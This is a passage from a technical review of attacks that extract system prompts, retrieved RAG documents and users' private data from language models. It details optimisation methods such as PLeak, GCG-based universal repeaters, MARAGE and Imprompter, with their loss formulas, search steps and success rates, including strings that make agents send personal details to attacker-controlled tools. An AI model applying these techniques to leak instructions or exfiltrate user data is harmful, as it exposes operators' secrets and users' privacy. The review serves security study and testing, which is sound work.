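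That correlation is good evidence that more consistent replies tend to be more accurate, but it does not make the score a measure of accuracy. If consistency were always 0.2 higher than true similarity, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. The result also depends on the threshold. All 41 commercial models that Zheng and colleagues tested in January 2026 passed at 0.7, but only 46.3% passed at 0.85.

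A more serious problem is that a model's replies can match each other for reasons unrelated to a hidden prompt. In one extraction that Zheng and colleagues present as successful, two replies name the same developer, list principles such as being helpful and honest, and mention refusing harmful requests. Their similarity is 0.891, but a chat model could learn in training to describe itself this way without a system prompt. Zheng and colleagues class 68% of their extractions as this generic kind, and only one model gave verbatim text. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never gave the right one in repeated attempts, so a false answer can be stable. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that for models with no public prompt, the score measures agreement and not accuracy.

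The outside checks are stronger evidence for the few systems they cover. The text extracted from xAI's Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt xAI had published. For one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the extracted text had a similarity of 0.94 to the text in the program's own files. This similarity is unrelated to the correlation of 0.94.

A published prompt may be out of date. Zhang and colleagues extracted the system prompt of Claude 3 Sonnet by asking for it in other languages and translating the replies back. The translations agreed with one another, but all of them lacked three sentences of the published prompt and included one that was not in it. Zhang and colleagues think it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt since publishing it. The model may instead have left out the same sentences each time, and the translations would agree in either case.

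Hui and colleagues also suggest running an application with the recovered prompt to see whether it answers like the original. Similar answers are weak evidence that the prompt is accurate. When Li and colleagues tried this on agents whose prompts they knew, poor reconstructions still produced fairly similar text, but most did not make the agent choose the same actions. They attributed the similar text to the underlying model's own understanding of the task. A rule such as the dentist's discount limit would show up only if a question triggered it.

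If the underlying model is available without the application, a tester can also ask it the same questions. Anything that appears in both sets of replies probably comes from training. Details the model would be unlikely to guess, such as an internal tool name or an odd numerical limit, are much better evidence of a leak when they appear only in the application's replies.

### Matching the measure to the harm

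If the harm is copied wording, as with a licensed document or a prompt that a company sells, word overlap is an appropriate measure. ROUGE-L recall measures how much of the text the model reproduced, but it allows gaps, so a long reply can match common words by chance. The longest unbroken run of matching words is less prone to this problem, and reporting both shows whether a score of 70% comes from one long passage or scattered words.

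If the harm comes from exposing the rules, the paraphrase in the dental example is the worst leak. The tester can list the rules beforehand and have a person or a language model check whether the reply gives each one correctly. Counting key terms, as Li and colleagues do, takes less work, but it would score "Always offer discounts above ten percent" as highly as the true rule because both contain the same terms.

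Li and colleagues also propose adversarial utility, which measures how useful a leak is to an attacker. It is the success rate of a follow-up prompt injection attack that uses the extracted prompt minus the success rate of one that does not. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. Adversarial utility is the only measure in this section that directly assesses a leak's consequences, and it works even when the extracted text looks little like the original.

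The first results of scoring a leak by how much it helps a follow-up attack are hard to interpret. On GPT-4o, one extraction method recovered 0.3% of the key terms, yet its output raised the follow-up attack's success rate from 13% to 41%. Li and colleagues say such gains occur because an attacker needs only the main constraints and noise does little harm, but this hardly fits a reconstruction with almost no key terms. The attacks with and without the extracted prompt also used differently worded instructions, so part of the gain may come from the wording. Repeating the test with an unrelated prompt in place of the extracted one would separate the two effects. The measure also leaves little room for improvement when the follow-up attack already works well without the prompt. If it succeeds 90% of the time, even a complete leak can add at most ten percentage points.

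For personal data, the tester should count the distinct people or records exposed and require an exact match on each sensitive detail. A reply that copies a medical note but gets the patient's name and phone number wrong has a high ROUGE-L score, though it may identify nobody. A one-line summary that reveals the correct name and diagnosis scores close to zero.

A success rate per query can mislead in the same way. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (*LeakDojo*, 2026) ran existing attacks against RAG systems with 200 queries each and recorded both the share of queries that caused a leak and the number of different passages leaked. One attack on a collection of scientific texts caused a leak with every query, but it kept retrieving the same passages, so it obtained only 6.7% of the number of different passages that 200 queries could have exposed. For a database of patients, the number of different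 passages reflects the harm better, provided that the tester checks each record against the database, since a model can invent a name and phone number as easily as it can invent a system prompt.

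## Extracting a system prompt the tester has not seen

PLeak, a method by Hui and colleagues, uses known "shadow" prompts because the tester cannot see the real one. It searches for one short string that makes a shadow model copy many of these prompts, since the same string may also make a model copy an unknown prompt. Operators can run this search against their own products to learn what an outsider could extract, because the search does not use the real prompt.

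*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* distinguishes such attacks, in which the model prints its instructions, from prompt stealing, in which the attacker works out the instructions from the application's ordinary answers.

### A loss with a different target for every prompt

The attacker first collects a set of shadow prompts and chooses a shadow model. For each shadow prompt, PLeak builds an imitation of the target application, with the shadow prompt as the system prompt and the candidate string as the user's message. The shadow model then computes how probable it is that the reply repeats the shadow prompt word for word. The loss combines the results for all the prompts:

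L(a) = − Σ (1/n) · [log p(s₁ | s, a) + log p(s₂ | s, a, s₁) + … + log p(sₙ | s, a, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)]

The sum runs over every shadow prompt s in the set, and the search can change only the adversarial string a. Each shadow prompt is part of the model's input, to the right of the bar, and its tokens s₁ to sₙ, to the left, are the text the model should output. The bracket is the log-probability of a complete copy, with each token's probability computed as if the model had already written all the earlier ones correctly.

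Dividing by n, the number of tokens in the prompt, gives every prompt the same weight. Without this division, a 190-token prompt would count about eight times as much as a 23-token one.

Zou and colleagues also summed losses over many requests to find a universal jailbreak. PLeak's target, by contrast, is the text in the model's own context, so it changes completely from one prompt to the next. A 12-token string is too short to contain 16 different system prompts, but it can lower the loss on all of them by making the model copy whatever text comes before it.

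The search can also lower the loss without finding a string that causes general copying. If the shadow prompts share phrases, the string may only make those phrases more probable. Testers check for this by running the finished string on prompts that the search never used. The check is weak if these held-out prompts contain the same phrases, as lists of role descriptions for chatbots often do. A convincing test therefore needs held-out prompts of a different kind as well as new examples of the same kind.

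### Why the search starts with the first tokens

Hu and colleagues argue that the first few tokens of a copied retrieved document are the hardest to elicit, because a model writes from left to right. The same applies to a system prompt. Before the model has written anything, a copy of the prompt competes with everything else a chatbot might say, such as a greeting or a refusal, so the adversarial string mainly has to get the copy started.

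A loss computed over a long prompt can hide a bad start. Suppose a prompt has 190 tokens, the first token has a probability of only 1%, and each later token already has a probability of about 99% because the formula assumes that the copy is under way. The search has to choose between two token swaps:

| Swap | Effect | Fall in loss over 190 tokens | Fall in loss over the first 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
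| A | Doubles the first token's probability to 2% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| B | Lowers the loss of every later token by 0.004 | 0.76 | 0.12 |

The search picks swap B when it scores candidate swaps over the whole prompt, even though swap B does nothing to make the model start copying. It picks swap A when it scores them over only the first 30 tokens.

PLeak's incremental search uses this effect. It first optimises the string to make the model output only the opening t tokens of each shadow prompt. It then increases t by a fixed step (30 or 50 tokens in most experiments) and continues optimising the same string, repeating this until t covers the longest shadow prompt.

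Within a stage, PLeak takes each position in the string, uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens and computes the true loss for every token on the shortlist. It keeps the best replacement and repeats this until the string stops changing. GCG tests a random sample of the shortlisted swaps and runs for a set number of steps. PLeak can also skip unwanted tokens, such as non-English words.

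Hui and colleagues tested steps of 50, 100, 150 and 200 tokens against Llama 2 on reading-comprehension prompts averaging 190 tokens. Exact match and substring match both fell as the steps got longer. A 200-token step is close to optimising on whole prompts at once, so this result is the most direct evidence that growing the target gradually helps.

The published description leaves out a detail that matters for reimplementing the method. Under its stated rule, a stage excludes every shadow prompt shorter than t. The prompts in one of the collections average 23 tokens and the step is 30, so the rule would exclude almost all of them from the start. The working code presumably uses the whole of a short prompt instead.

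### Comparing several replies

PLeak optimises several strings separately and sends each one to the target. It compares the replies in pairs, collects the sentences that both contain, and takes the longest shared text as its reconstruction. If one reply from the dentist's chatbot adds a greeting before the system prompt and another adds an offer of help after it, the comparison removes both additions. If one reply omits a rule, both replies in another pair may still include it.

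This step is why several queries recovered more of the prompts on Poe than a single query did. It cannot remove a sentence that the model adds to every reply, and it can lose a sentence that only one reply copied correctly. The published pseudocode compares each reply with itself, which would always return the longest reply in full, so an implementation has to skip those comparisons.

### Results when the attacker has the same model

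In Hui and colleagues' main experiments, the shadow model was the same model as the target, and the shadow prompts came from the same collection as the secret ones. The attacker therefore had the target's gradients and knew what kind of prompt to expect, and lacked only the prompt itself. This is easier than attacking an unknown service.

The experiments covered five collections of prompts and five models. The finance and film-review prompts consist of an instruction and a few worked examples, while the role descriptions, reading-comprehension prompts and social-reasoning prompts contain only instructions. The models were GPT-J, OPT, Falcon, Llama 2 and Vicuna, all released between 2021 and 2023 with about 6 or 7 billion parameters. GPT-J and OPT were trained only to predict text, not to keep instructions secret. The results show how well the search works, but they are poor evidence of how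 much a model from 2026 would leak. Optimising the strings for a model of this size took about two hours on one A100 GPU.

The table gives the results for Llama 2. The GCG column is GCG adapted to PLeak's goal of copying system prompts.

| Prompts | Average length in tokens | PLeak, substring match | GCG, substring match | Hand-written queries of Zhang and colleagues, substring match | PLeak, exact match |
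|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 57 | 92.7% | 5.3% | 11.3% | 92.7% |
| Film reviews | 51 | 76.1% | 6.3% | 11.7% | 75.5% |
| Role descriptions | 77 | 99.2% | 86.7% | 48.0% | 72.8% |
| Reading comprehension | 190 | 93.8% | 1.6% | 36.3% | 91.7% |
| Social reasoning | 23 | 87.1% | 38.7% | 48.0% | 32.7% |

PLeak's exact match averages 82.3% across all 25 combinations of model and collection, against about 19% for the adapted GCG. Its substring match is above 90% in 15 of the combinations. On the social-reasoning prompts, substring match is much higher than exact match because the model usually printed the whole system prompt but added other text, which still leaks the secret.

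Incremental search cannot explain all of PLeak's advantage over GCG. On the social-reasoning prompts, PLeak's step is longer than the average prompt, so the search is barely incremental, yet PLeak still does more than twice as well. It also differs from GCG in how it tests candidates and when it stops. The description of the GCG baseline gives no string length or number of steps, so part of the gap may come from how the researchers configured it.

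The gap is smaller on Vicuna, whose training data included users' conversations. On the finance prompts, the hand-written queries reached 62.4% and PLeak 79.9%. Hui and colleagues explain that Vicuna has learned to follow requests, so simply asking it to repeat the prompt often works. Optimisation adds most when the model does not respond to such a request.

### What makes the attack stronger or weaker

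The attack works better with more shadow prompts. On role descriptions with Llama 2, going from two shadow prompts to eight raised exact match from 40.1% to 72.8% and substring match from 64.1% to 99.2%. Even with two, the attack found a string that made the model repeat most of the other prompts in full. The main results give the same figures as the eight-prompt test, but the paper lists a default of 16 shadow prompts for them, so one of these numbers is probably a mistake.

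The attack string can be very short. Against OPT and the reading-comprehension prompts, a string of 8 tokens gave 42.9% exact match and a string of 10 tokens gave 90.2%. Longer strings brought smaller gains up to 16 tokens, and 18 tokens were no better. In the number test of Geiping and colleagues, longer targets needed longer strings. In this attack, about ten tokens were enough to extract prompts averaging 190 tokens, because the string only has to make the model start copying text already in its context.

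The decoding method changes the result as much as the size of the shadow set does. On the film-review prompts, PLeak's exact-match rate fell from 97.1% with beam search to 55.7% with sampling. A mixture of the two, which keeps several partial texts but draws their next tokens at random, gave 75.5%. The main results report the same figure, so Llama 2 probably used the mixture by default.

Results may also vary between runs. Hui and colleagues compared starting points for the search by attacking Falcon with the social-reasoning prompts. The search reached 99.4% exact match when it started from random tokens and 91.5% when it started from a written instruction. Random tokens are the default, yet the main results show only 76.6% for the same model and prompts. Either the set-up differed in a way the paper does not mention, or the outcome varies a great deal between runs. Differences of a few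 points between attacks therefore mean little unless the researchers repeated the search.

The kind of shadow prompt affects extraction more than its subject does. The table shows how often a string optimised on one collection of prompts made the model output complete prompts from another.

| Shadow prompts | Finance | Film reviews | Role descriptions | Reading comprehension | Social reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
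| Finance | – | 99.3% | 99.6% | 90.5% | 97.2% |
| Film reviews | 99.5% | – | 99.2% | 88.6% | 98.7% |
| Role descriptions | 75.8% | 52.9% | – | 72.5% | 99.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 38.9% | 24.1% | 99.6% | – | 95.8% |
| Social reasoning | 43.2% | 23.3% | 98.2% | 72.5% | – |

Strings optimised on prompts with worked examples also extracted prompts without them. Strings optimised only on prompts without them often failed on prompts with worked examples, and gave the worst result, 23.3%. Hui and colleagues attribute this to the different composition of the prompts. A tester whose shadow prompts are simpler than the real one could therefore wrongly conclude that the real prompt is safe. Prompts with more worked examples are also harder to copy in full. On the finance prompts, both match rates fell as the number of examples rose from one to four.

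Changing the language lowers the recovery rate less. On Llama 2 with the film-review collection, strings optimised on English shadow prompts recovered 57.4% of Chinese and 48.9% of German system prompts exactly. The English figure for the same model and collection is 75.5%, although the paper describes the results as on par with English. The result is still good evidence that the strings cause copying in general, since a string that only made certain English words more probable would not make the model output German text.

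### Universal repeaters

Geiping and colleagues used GCG to look for a single string that would make Llama-2-7B-Chat repeat any system prompt, even when instructed never to reveal it. At each step, the search drew 16 prompts from a training collection and scored all the candidate strings on the same 16, so that no candidate could win just because its prompts were easier. Drawing new prompts at each step makes it harder for the string to adapt to particular ones, whereas PLeak optimises on the same set throughout.

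The search targeted all the text before the string at once, rather than in stages. The string it found had an average overlap of 90.4% on held-out prompts. By this definition, the target would also include the added instruction, which is the same in every test, so some of the overlap may be text the attacker already knew. A string that also made the model send the prompt to the attacker through an imaginary email tool reached 54.7%.

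Differences in the prompts explain much of the gap between these results and GCG's poor results in the PLeak experiments. The training collection consisted of role descriptions for ChatGPT, and the adapted GCG also did well on role descriptions with Llama 2, at 86.7%. The measures differ too, since average overlap gives credit for partial copies. On another collection of system prompts, Geiping and colleagues obtained lower figures for Llama-2-7B-Chat and still lower ones for two larger models, 61.8% for Llama-2-13B-Chat and 40.2% for Vicuna-13B.

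### Concentrating the search on the hardest tokens

PLeak lengthens its target in stages, but a search can also target only the opening tokens. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a string to make the model output the first 16 tokens of its system prompt and relies on the model to continue. One of Hui and colleagues' baselines is a different method, also called AutoDAN, which evolves hand-written prompts with a genetic algorithm. It leaked far fewer system prompts than PLeak.

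Zhu and colleagues' method builds a readable string one token at a time. For each new token, it shortlists candidates by adding two scores, one from the gradient of the target's probability and one for how natural the token would be after the text so far. It then computes both quantities exactly for each candidate and draws one at random, with better candidates more likely. It repeats this until the best candidate recurs, then moves to the next position. The naturalness score dominates when grammar allows only one or two continuations, but when many words would fit, the target's probability decides between them.

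The researchers optimised strings on 25 system prompts and tested them on 25 others, counting a reply as a success if its ROUGE score exceeded 0.7. The strings succeeded 95.6% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 77.8% on Vicuna-13B. A plain request for the previous instructions succeeded 2% of the time on both models, but this is a weak comparison because it used only one wording and much better hand-written queries existed.

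A larger weakness of the design is that the attacker may have known the opening of each prompt in advance. To imitate a developer who wants secrecy, Zhu and colleagues began each prompt with an instruction not to share the text. In the examples they print, this instruction is identical and longer than 16 tokens. If the other prompts also begin this way, the search had one fixed target, much like a jailbreak opening. The rest of each prompt still had to come from the context, so the high scores on held-out prompts show that forcing the opening can make the model copy a long text, but not that the method can find the opening of a prompt whose first words are unknown.

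Another approach keeps the whole prompt as the target but gives more weight to the tokens that the model finds hardest. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, call their method ATLA. If Lᵢ is the loss on token i, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(Lᵢ/α) / [exp(L₁/α) + … + exp(Lₙ/α)]

and the search minimises the weighted sum w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ. The setting α controls how strongly the method favours hard tokens. Take a three-token target with losses of 2, 0.1 and 0.1. The ordinary mean is 0.73. With α = 1, the weights are about 0.77, 0.115 and 0.115, and the weighted loss is 1.56, almost all of it from the first token. A smaller α puts nearly all the weight on the worst token, while a very large one brings back the ordinary mean.

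Wang and Qi designed this loss for jailbreaking, where the hardest tokens tend to be the formatting words of a compliant answer, such as "Sure" or "step". It also suits copying, because a single wrong token can end a copy and averaging the loss over a long prompt can give that token too little weight.

Their test followed the set-up of Geiping and colleagues, including the instruction not to leak. They optimised a string for 250 steps on 80% of 170 role descriptions and tested it on the remaining 34.

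| Measure | Greedy decoding, ATLA | Greedy decoding, plain loss | Sampling, ATLA | Sampling, plain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token overlap | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| String similarity | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The weighted loss does better on every measure, but with 34 test prompts the smaller gaps could easily be chance. The averages also do not show how many prompts leaked completely. The test prompts are again role descriptions, and the plain loss already does well on them, which leaves little room for a better loss to improve on it.

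Attacks can be optimised on shadow prompts without gradients. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* lists PLeak alongside LeakAgent, which uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach a model to write attacks that extract private text, including system prompts.

### What the strings have in common

The strings Geiping and colleagues found look like nonsense, but many contain fragments of programming or typesetting commands, often related to headers or to printing a record of earlier steps. The researchers suggest that these fragments lead the model to treat the input as code to execute, which weakens the effect of the rules it learned for conversation.

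Attack strings also switch language in the middle. Those that make the model repeat its system prompt often contain words for "first", sometimes in German, which indicate the position of the text to copy. Other fragments resemble the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply in the chat template. Unclosed brackets and quotation marks have a similar effect. The model sometimes closes them in its reply, as if still completing the user's text, and then returns to normal conversation.

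Geiping and colleagues also found glitch tokens across all their attacks on Llama 2. These tokens entered the vocabulary because they were common in the text used to build the tokenizer, but they were rare in the model's training data. The model can behave erratically when they appear in its input.

To find out which kinds of tokens matter, the researchers restricted the tokens the search could use. The figures below are average overlaps on Llama-2-7B-Chat for system prompts from the other collection.

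| Tokens allowed | Number of tokens available | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary keyboard characters, including words and code | 25,420 | 69.1% and 72.9% (two strings) |
| Non-Latin characters and symbols | 6,090 | 82.3% |
| Punctuation and other non-alphabetic characters | 1,582 | 80.2% |
| Chinese characters | 700 | 63.3% |

Strings with no words did better than strings that could use any character on the keyboard. This may be because the restricted vocabulary has a higher share of useful tokens, such as brackets, so the search wastes fewer tests. With so few strings, the difference could also be due to luck in the search. In a separate comparison, removing brackets, dots and programming keywords or allowing only English words made the attack less effective but did not stop it. Geiping and colleagues conclude that the strings their search found have these features, but that an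 attack can work without them.

The strings that Hui and colleagues publish for live chatbots support that conclusion. They are slightly garbled English requests to restate the instructions, with few code fragments and no foreign words. PLeak can start from a written instruction instead of random tokens, which may be why its strings stay close to English. Zhu and colleagues design their strings to be readable, so a tester who looks only for gibberish would miss both kinds.

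## Extracting long retrieved documents and agents' private data

A document retrieved by a RAG system can be several times longer than the system prompts PLeak was designed to extract. Hu and colleagues found that GCG and PLeak performed poorly at extracting whole documents word for word, so they designed MARAGE to replace them.

### Why long documents strain the earlier searches

GCG tests hundreds of candidate strings in each step, and a graphics processor can test them side by side only if they all fit in its memory. To compute the loss for one candidate, the model produces a score for every vocabulary token at every position in the target. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and two bytes per score, the scores for 512 candidates take up about 1.3 GB for a ten-token jailbreak opening and about 109 GB for an 830-token document. Hu and colleagues used a processor with 80 GB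 of memory. Extrapolating from shorter targets, they estimate that GCG needs more than 1,000 GB for these scores and everything else it stores once the target exceeds 300 words.

PLeak cuts memory use to about a quarter by storing each of the model's numbers in 4 bits. That was enough for system prompts but not for documents of 830 tokens. To save memory, Hu and colleagues also switched off caching, which lets a model reuse earlier computations while it generates text. They say generation time then grows roughly with the square of the target's length, so doubling the document's length roughly quadruples the time.

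They therefore cut the number of candidates that GCG tests in each step from 512 to 16. Memory limits only how many candidates a processor can test at once, so they could have tested all 512 in 32 batches of 16, which would have taken about 32 times as long. The cut weakens GCG as a baseline, because its poor scores on long documents are partly due to the reduced computation.

PLeak had a different problem. Its strings often made the model reproduce only the tokens from the first 50-token stage of the incremental search, followed by jumbled text. Hu and colleagues think the string fits that first stage so closely that the search gets stuck and cannot find changes that lower the total loss as the target grows.

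### MARAGE's loss and search

In a RAG system, the model reads the system prompt, then the retrieved document, then the user's question. The attacker writes the question and appends the adversarial string to it, so the string comes after the document. If the string makes the model repeat the text above it, the model will copy whichever document the system fetched. The attacker optimises the string on their own documents, as PLeak does with shadow prompts.

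MARAGE's loss gives each token of the document less weight than the one before:

L = −Σ_d [α · log p(d₁ | input) + α² · log p(d₂ | input, d₁) + … + αⁿ · log p(dₙ | input, d₁, …, dₙ₋₁)]

The sum runs over all training documents d, and n is the number of tokens in each. The decay rate α is below 1. At α = 0.9, the best rate tested, the weight is 0.9 for token 1, 0.000027 for token 100 and about 2.5 × 10⁻³⁷ for token 800.

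Hu and colleagues stress that MARAGE, unlike PLeak, exposes the whole document to the search at once. The formula includes every token, but at this decay rate the first 10 tokens hold 65% of the total weight and the first 50 hold 99.5%. Improving the prediction of token 100 barely lowers the loss, and rounding at ordinary precision erases token 800's contribution. In practice, the search optimises the opening of the document and relies on the model to continue copying.

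Hu and colleagues compared decay rates on Llama 3, using documents not used in the search. The string extracted 29.3% of the documents in full with equal weights, 72.0% with a decay rate of 0.95, and 79.6% with a rate of 0.9. They report no results for rates below 0.9, so a steeper decay might work better.

The same arithmetic undermines their explanation of why MARAGE beats PLeak. MARAGE's weights cover roughly the same stretch of text as PLeak's first stage, so its advantage cannot come from optimising later tokens. It could come from the extra weight on the first few tokens, the different search method, or PLeak's later stages breaking a string that had worked. Running PLeak's stages with MARAGE's search would help separate these causes.

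MARAGE adapts PEZ's search over continuous embeddings. Because this search doesn't test a list of candidates, it needs only about 48 GB of memory for targets of around 600 words. MARAGE can also sum gradients from several models whose embeddings have the same length, which is meant to help the string work on unseen models.

PEZ succeeds here although it forced none of the exact strings in the tests by Zou and colleagues. In those tests the optimised tokens had to determine every word of the target, whereas here, as with system prompts, they only have to make the model copy text from its context. Many different strings can probably do that, so an imprecise search that takes little compute can find one.

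Hu and colleagues optimised strings on web pages and tested them on biology abstracts. The share of documents extracted from Llama 3 rose from 28.0% with 5-token strings to 88.3% with 20 tokens, then fell to 78.0% with 40, a decline they attribute to overfitting. Optimising on 50 documents instead of 5 raised the share from 42.0% to 88.3%.

### Results on five models

For the main tests, Hu and colleagues optimised one string per model on 50 web pages. They then tested the string on the same model with other web pages and with three collections that the search had not used. They had full access to each model's weights. They simulated retrieval by pasting questions and their paired documents from datasets into the prompt.

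Their "exact match" is a substring match that ignores line breaks and special characters. The table gives the share of documents that passed this test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 13 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely ones.

| Collection | Average tokens | Perplexity | MARAGE | GCG, 16 candidates | PLeak | Hand-written request |
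|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 830 | 12.9 | 79.6% | 4.8% | 0.6% | 8.2% |
| Biology abstracts | 160 | 10.5 | 88.3% | 9.7% | 65.0% | 21.7% |
| Groups of short documents | 686 | 6.2 | 95.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 26.3% |
| Text written by ChatGPT | 297 | 4.2 | 98.0% | 20.0% | 4.0% | 40.0% |

MARAGE succeeds more often as the text becomes more predictable, but its success does not rise or fall consistently with length. PLeak did well only on the shortest collection, which supports the claim that it fails on long targets.

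However, the older methods still extracted most of the long documents from some of the other four models (GPT-J, Vicuna, OPT and Mistral). PLeak extracted 76.8% of the 830-token web pages from OPT, compared with 88.6% for MARAGE. On the 686-token collection, GCG extracted 92.3% of the documents from Vicuna with only 16 candidates, compared with MARAGE's 94.7%. MARAGE was more consistent, with the highest rate in all 20 combinations of model and collection. Its lowest rate was 46.8%, for web pages on Mistral, which sometimes failed to reproduce unpredictable text such as passages full of special characters.

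On OPT, MARAGE scored lower than PLeak on BLEU and semantic similarity despite copying more documents in full. The model often continued past the end of the document and printed the question and the adversarial string, which lowers both scores.

The extraction rate also depends on the decoding method. On the biology abstracts, the same string extracted 88.3% of the documents with beam search, 69.3% with sampling and 64.7% with greedy decoding. The beam search figure equals the main result for that model and collection, so the main results probably used beam search. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower rate under greedy decoding to its tendency to produce repetitive text.

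The first token of the copy may also matter. If it ranks second, greedy decoding never starts copying. Beam search keeps the second-ranked token for a few more steps, and the copy soon outscores the other candidates because each further token is nearly certain. Hu and colleagues expect real RAG systems to use beam search or something close to it, but commercial chat services usually sample, so 69.3% is the better guide for them.

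### How long the string's influence lasts

To explain why MARAGE works on long documents, Hu and colleagues ran Llama 3 on 50 web pages with their questions, both with and without an adversarial string. At several points in each reply, they recorded the output of one attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the text. They then trained a linear classifier, known as a probe, on 60% of the recordings to detect whether the input had contained the string, and tested it on the rest.

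They scored the classifier by how much it reduced uncertainty about the answer, in bits. With equal numbers of attacked and clean inputs, a score of 1 means that the classifier always knows which is which, and a score near 0 means that it has learned nothing useful. These are the scores for the last layer they examined:

| String | Token 5 of the reply | Token 10 | Token 50 | Token 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
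| MARAGE | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| PLeak | 0.827 | 0.615 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Hand-written request | 0.458 | 0.259 | 0.082 | 0.025 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that MARAGE's string keeps influencing the model, while the influence of the other two fades within 50 tokens. They suggest that the hand-written request fails because the model goes back to answering the user's question.

The scores fit the extraction results but do not explain them. The model answers the question when given a clean input, but under a successful attack it is partway through copying a document. A classifier can distinguish copying from answering regardless of what caused the copying, so the high score at token 100 may only show that the model is still copying. A hand-written request that produced complete copies might score just as highly.

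The decay weights also make it less likely that the string steers the model throughout the copy, because improving token 100 hardly changed the loss during the search. A more direct test would be to let the model copy 50 tokens, delete the string from its context and see whether the copying continues. If it did, the model's tendency to finish a copy it has started would be enough to sustain the copying without the string.

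The experiment is also small. The classifier learned from 60 recordings of thousands of numbers each, so a score near zero could mean that it failed to learn a real difference. The measurements stop at token 100, so they give no evidence about the rest of the documents, which average 830 tokens.

### Getting the document into the context

*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) defines verbatim leakage as a sequence in which the attacker sends a command-like query, the retriever selects the documents most relevant to it, and the model reproduces parts of them. The tests of MARAGE simulated retrieval, so they covered only the last step, but a real attacker's query must also get the documents retrieved.

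Zhang and colleagues measured retrieval and copying separately in LeakDojo, where each attack combines a changing query with a fixed request to repeat the retrieved text. They found that total leakage is close to the product of two rates: the number of different passages the queries retrieve, as a share of the maximum possible, and how often the model leaks. For example, one attack that used random web text as queries against a collection of company emails retrieved 87.4% of the maximum, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash leaked in response to 88.5% of the queries. The product is 77%, and the attack obtained 72.3%.

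With OpenAI's o4-mini, the same queries retrieved almost as many passages, but only 31.7% caused a leak and the total fell to 20.7%. An optimised string like MARAGE's could raise the leak rate but not the retrieval rate. On some models it could add little, since the fixed request already made GPT-5.1 leak in response to 99.5% of queries to a scientific collection. That test is looser than MARAGE's, because it counts a reply that reproduces just over half of a passage as a leak.

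An adversarial string can also interfere with retrieval, because the retriever usually turns the whole message, including any appended command, into one embedding and fetches the documents closest to it. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in agents that store memories of earlier conversations and search them in the same way. Adding one fixed command to queries on different subjects, such as health and finance, pulled their embeddings together, so the queries retrieved overlapping records.

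Gao and colleagues then used GCG, with a loss that combined both goals, to look for a command that would control the model and leave the query's embedding almost unchanged. Improving one goal made the other worse, and no string achieved both. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence for MARAGE, because a string that makes the model copy a pasted document perfectly might cause a real system to retrieve the wrong document. Operators testing their own RAG system should therefore run the real retriever with the string in place.

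Other researchers have optimised the query itself. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, DGEA, which uses gradients to find a point in embedding space far from everything already extracted, then builds text whose embedding lies near that point. DGEA assumes the attacker knows which embedding model the target uses. It is the attack that kept retrieving the same passages in the LeakDojo tests. With Gemini 3 Flash, it obtained only 5.0% to 11.2% of the possible total, against 37.0% to 72.3% for random web text.

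SNAPRAG extracts a knowledge base without needing the target's embedding model or its gradients. It builds new queries by changing tokens in passages it has already extracted until their embeddings from a local model are far enough from those of earlier queries, then adds a fixed request for the retrieved text. It recovered up to 96.9% of a knowledge base within a set number of queries, and needed up to 6.77 times fewer queries than rival methods to recover half of one. When Coşğun and colleagues added a defence that screened both queries and replies, it still recovered between 50.7% and 96.3%.

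In the agents that *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) examines, the model chooses which search tool to use and writes the search terms itself. An adversarial string may therefore never reach the retriever, but the attacker also loses control over which documents come back. The attacker in that paper sends ordinary requests and sees only the final answers, not the agent's instructions or the tools' output.

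### Making an agent send data out

In all these attacks, the attacker types the message and reads the reply. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, because a third party can supply some of the text they read, such as a web page, an email or a prompt shared online. In this case the victim is the user, and the attacker cannot see the conversation, so the injected text has to make the agent send private data out through a tool.

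When a language model writes a tool call in the required format, the software around it runs the tool. Geiping and colleagues optimised a string that made Llama 2 send its system prompt through an imaginary email tool. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) later used gradients to attack real products, extending GCG to find strings that make an agent pick out private details from a conversation and pass them to a tool that contacts an address the attacker controls.

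The right tool call differs for each conversation, so the search averages its loss over many training conversations. If c is a conversation, x the adversarial string, y the tool call wanted for that conversation and y₀ the fixed opening that all the calls share, the loss for one conversation is

−log p(y | c, x) − λ · log p(y₀ | c, x)

The opening is also part of y, so its tokens count 1 + λ times. MARAGE also gives extra weight to the start of the target, but for a different reason. A tool call with one wrong character in its format will not run, and the ordinary loss may penalise such a small error too little.

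Fu and colleagues optimised their strings on open models, then tried them on two commercial chatbots that probably ran related models, Mistral's LeChat and the Chinese service ChatGLM. For the test on personal data, they used 49 real conversations about matters such as job and visa applications, with invented details in place of redacted ones. They optimised the strings on 24 conversations and tested them on the other 25, which contained an average of 7.4 personal details each. The table compares the optimised strings with a plain written instruction.

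| Product | Text given to the agent | Valid tool call | Share of sent terms that were personal details | Share of personal details sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat | Optimised string | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
| LeChat | Written instruction | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% |
| ChatGLM | First optimised string | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGLM | Second optimised string | 92% | 34.7% | 63.0% |
| ChatGLM | Written instruction | 40% | 89.1% | 48.1% |

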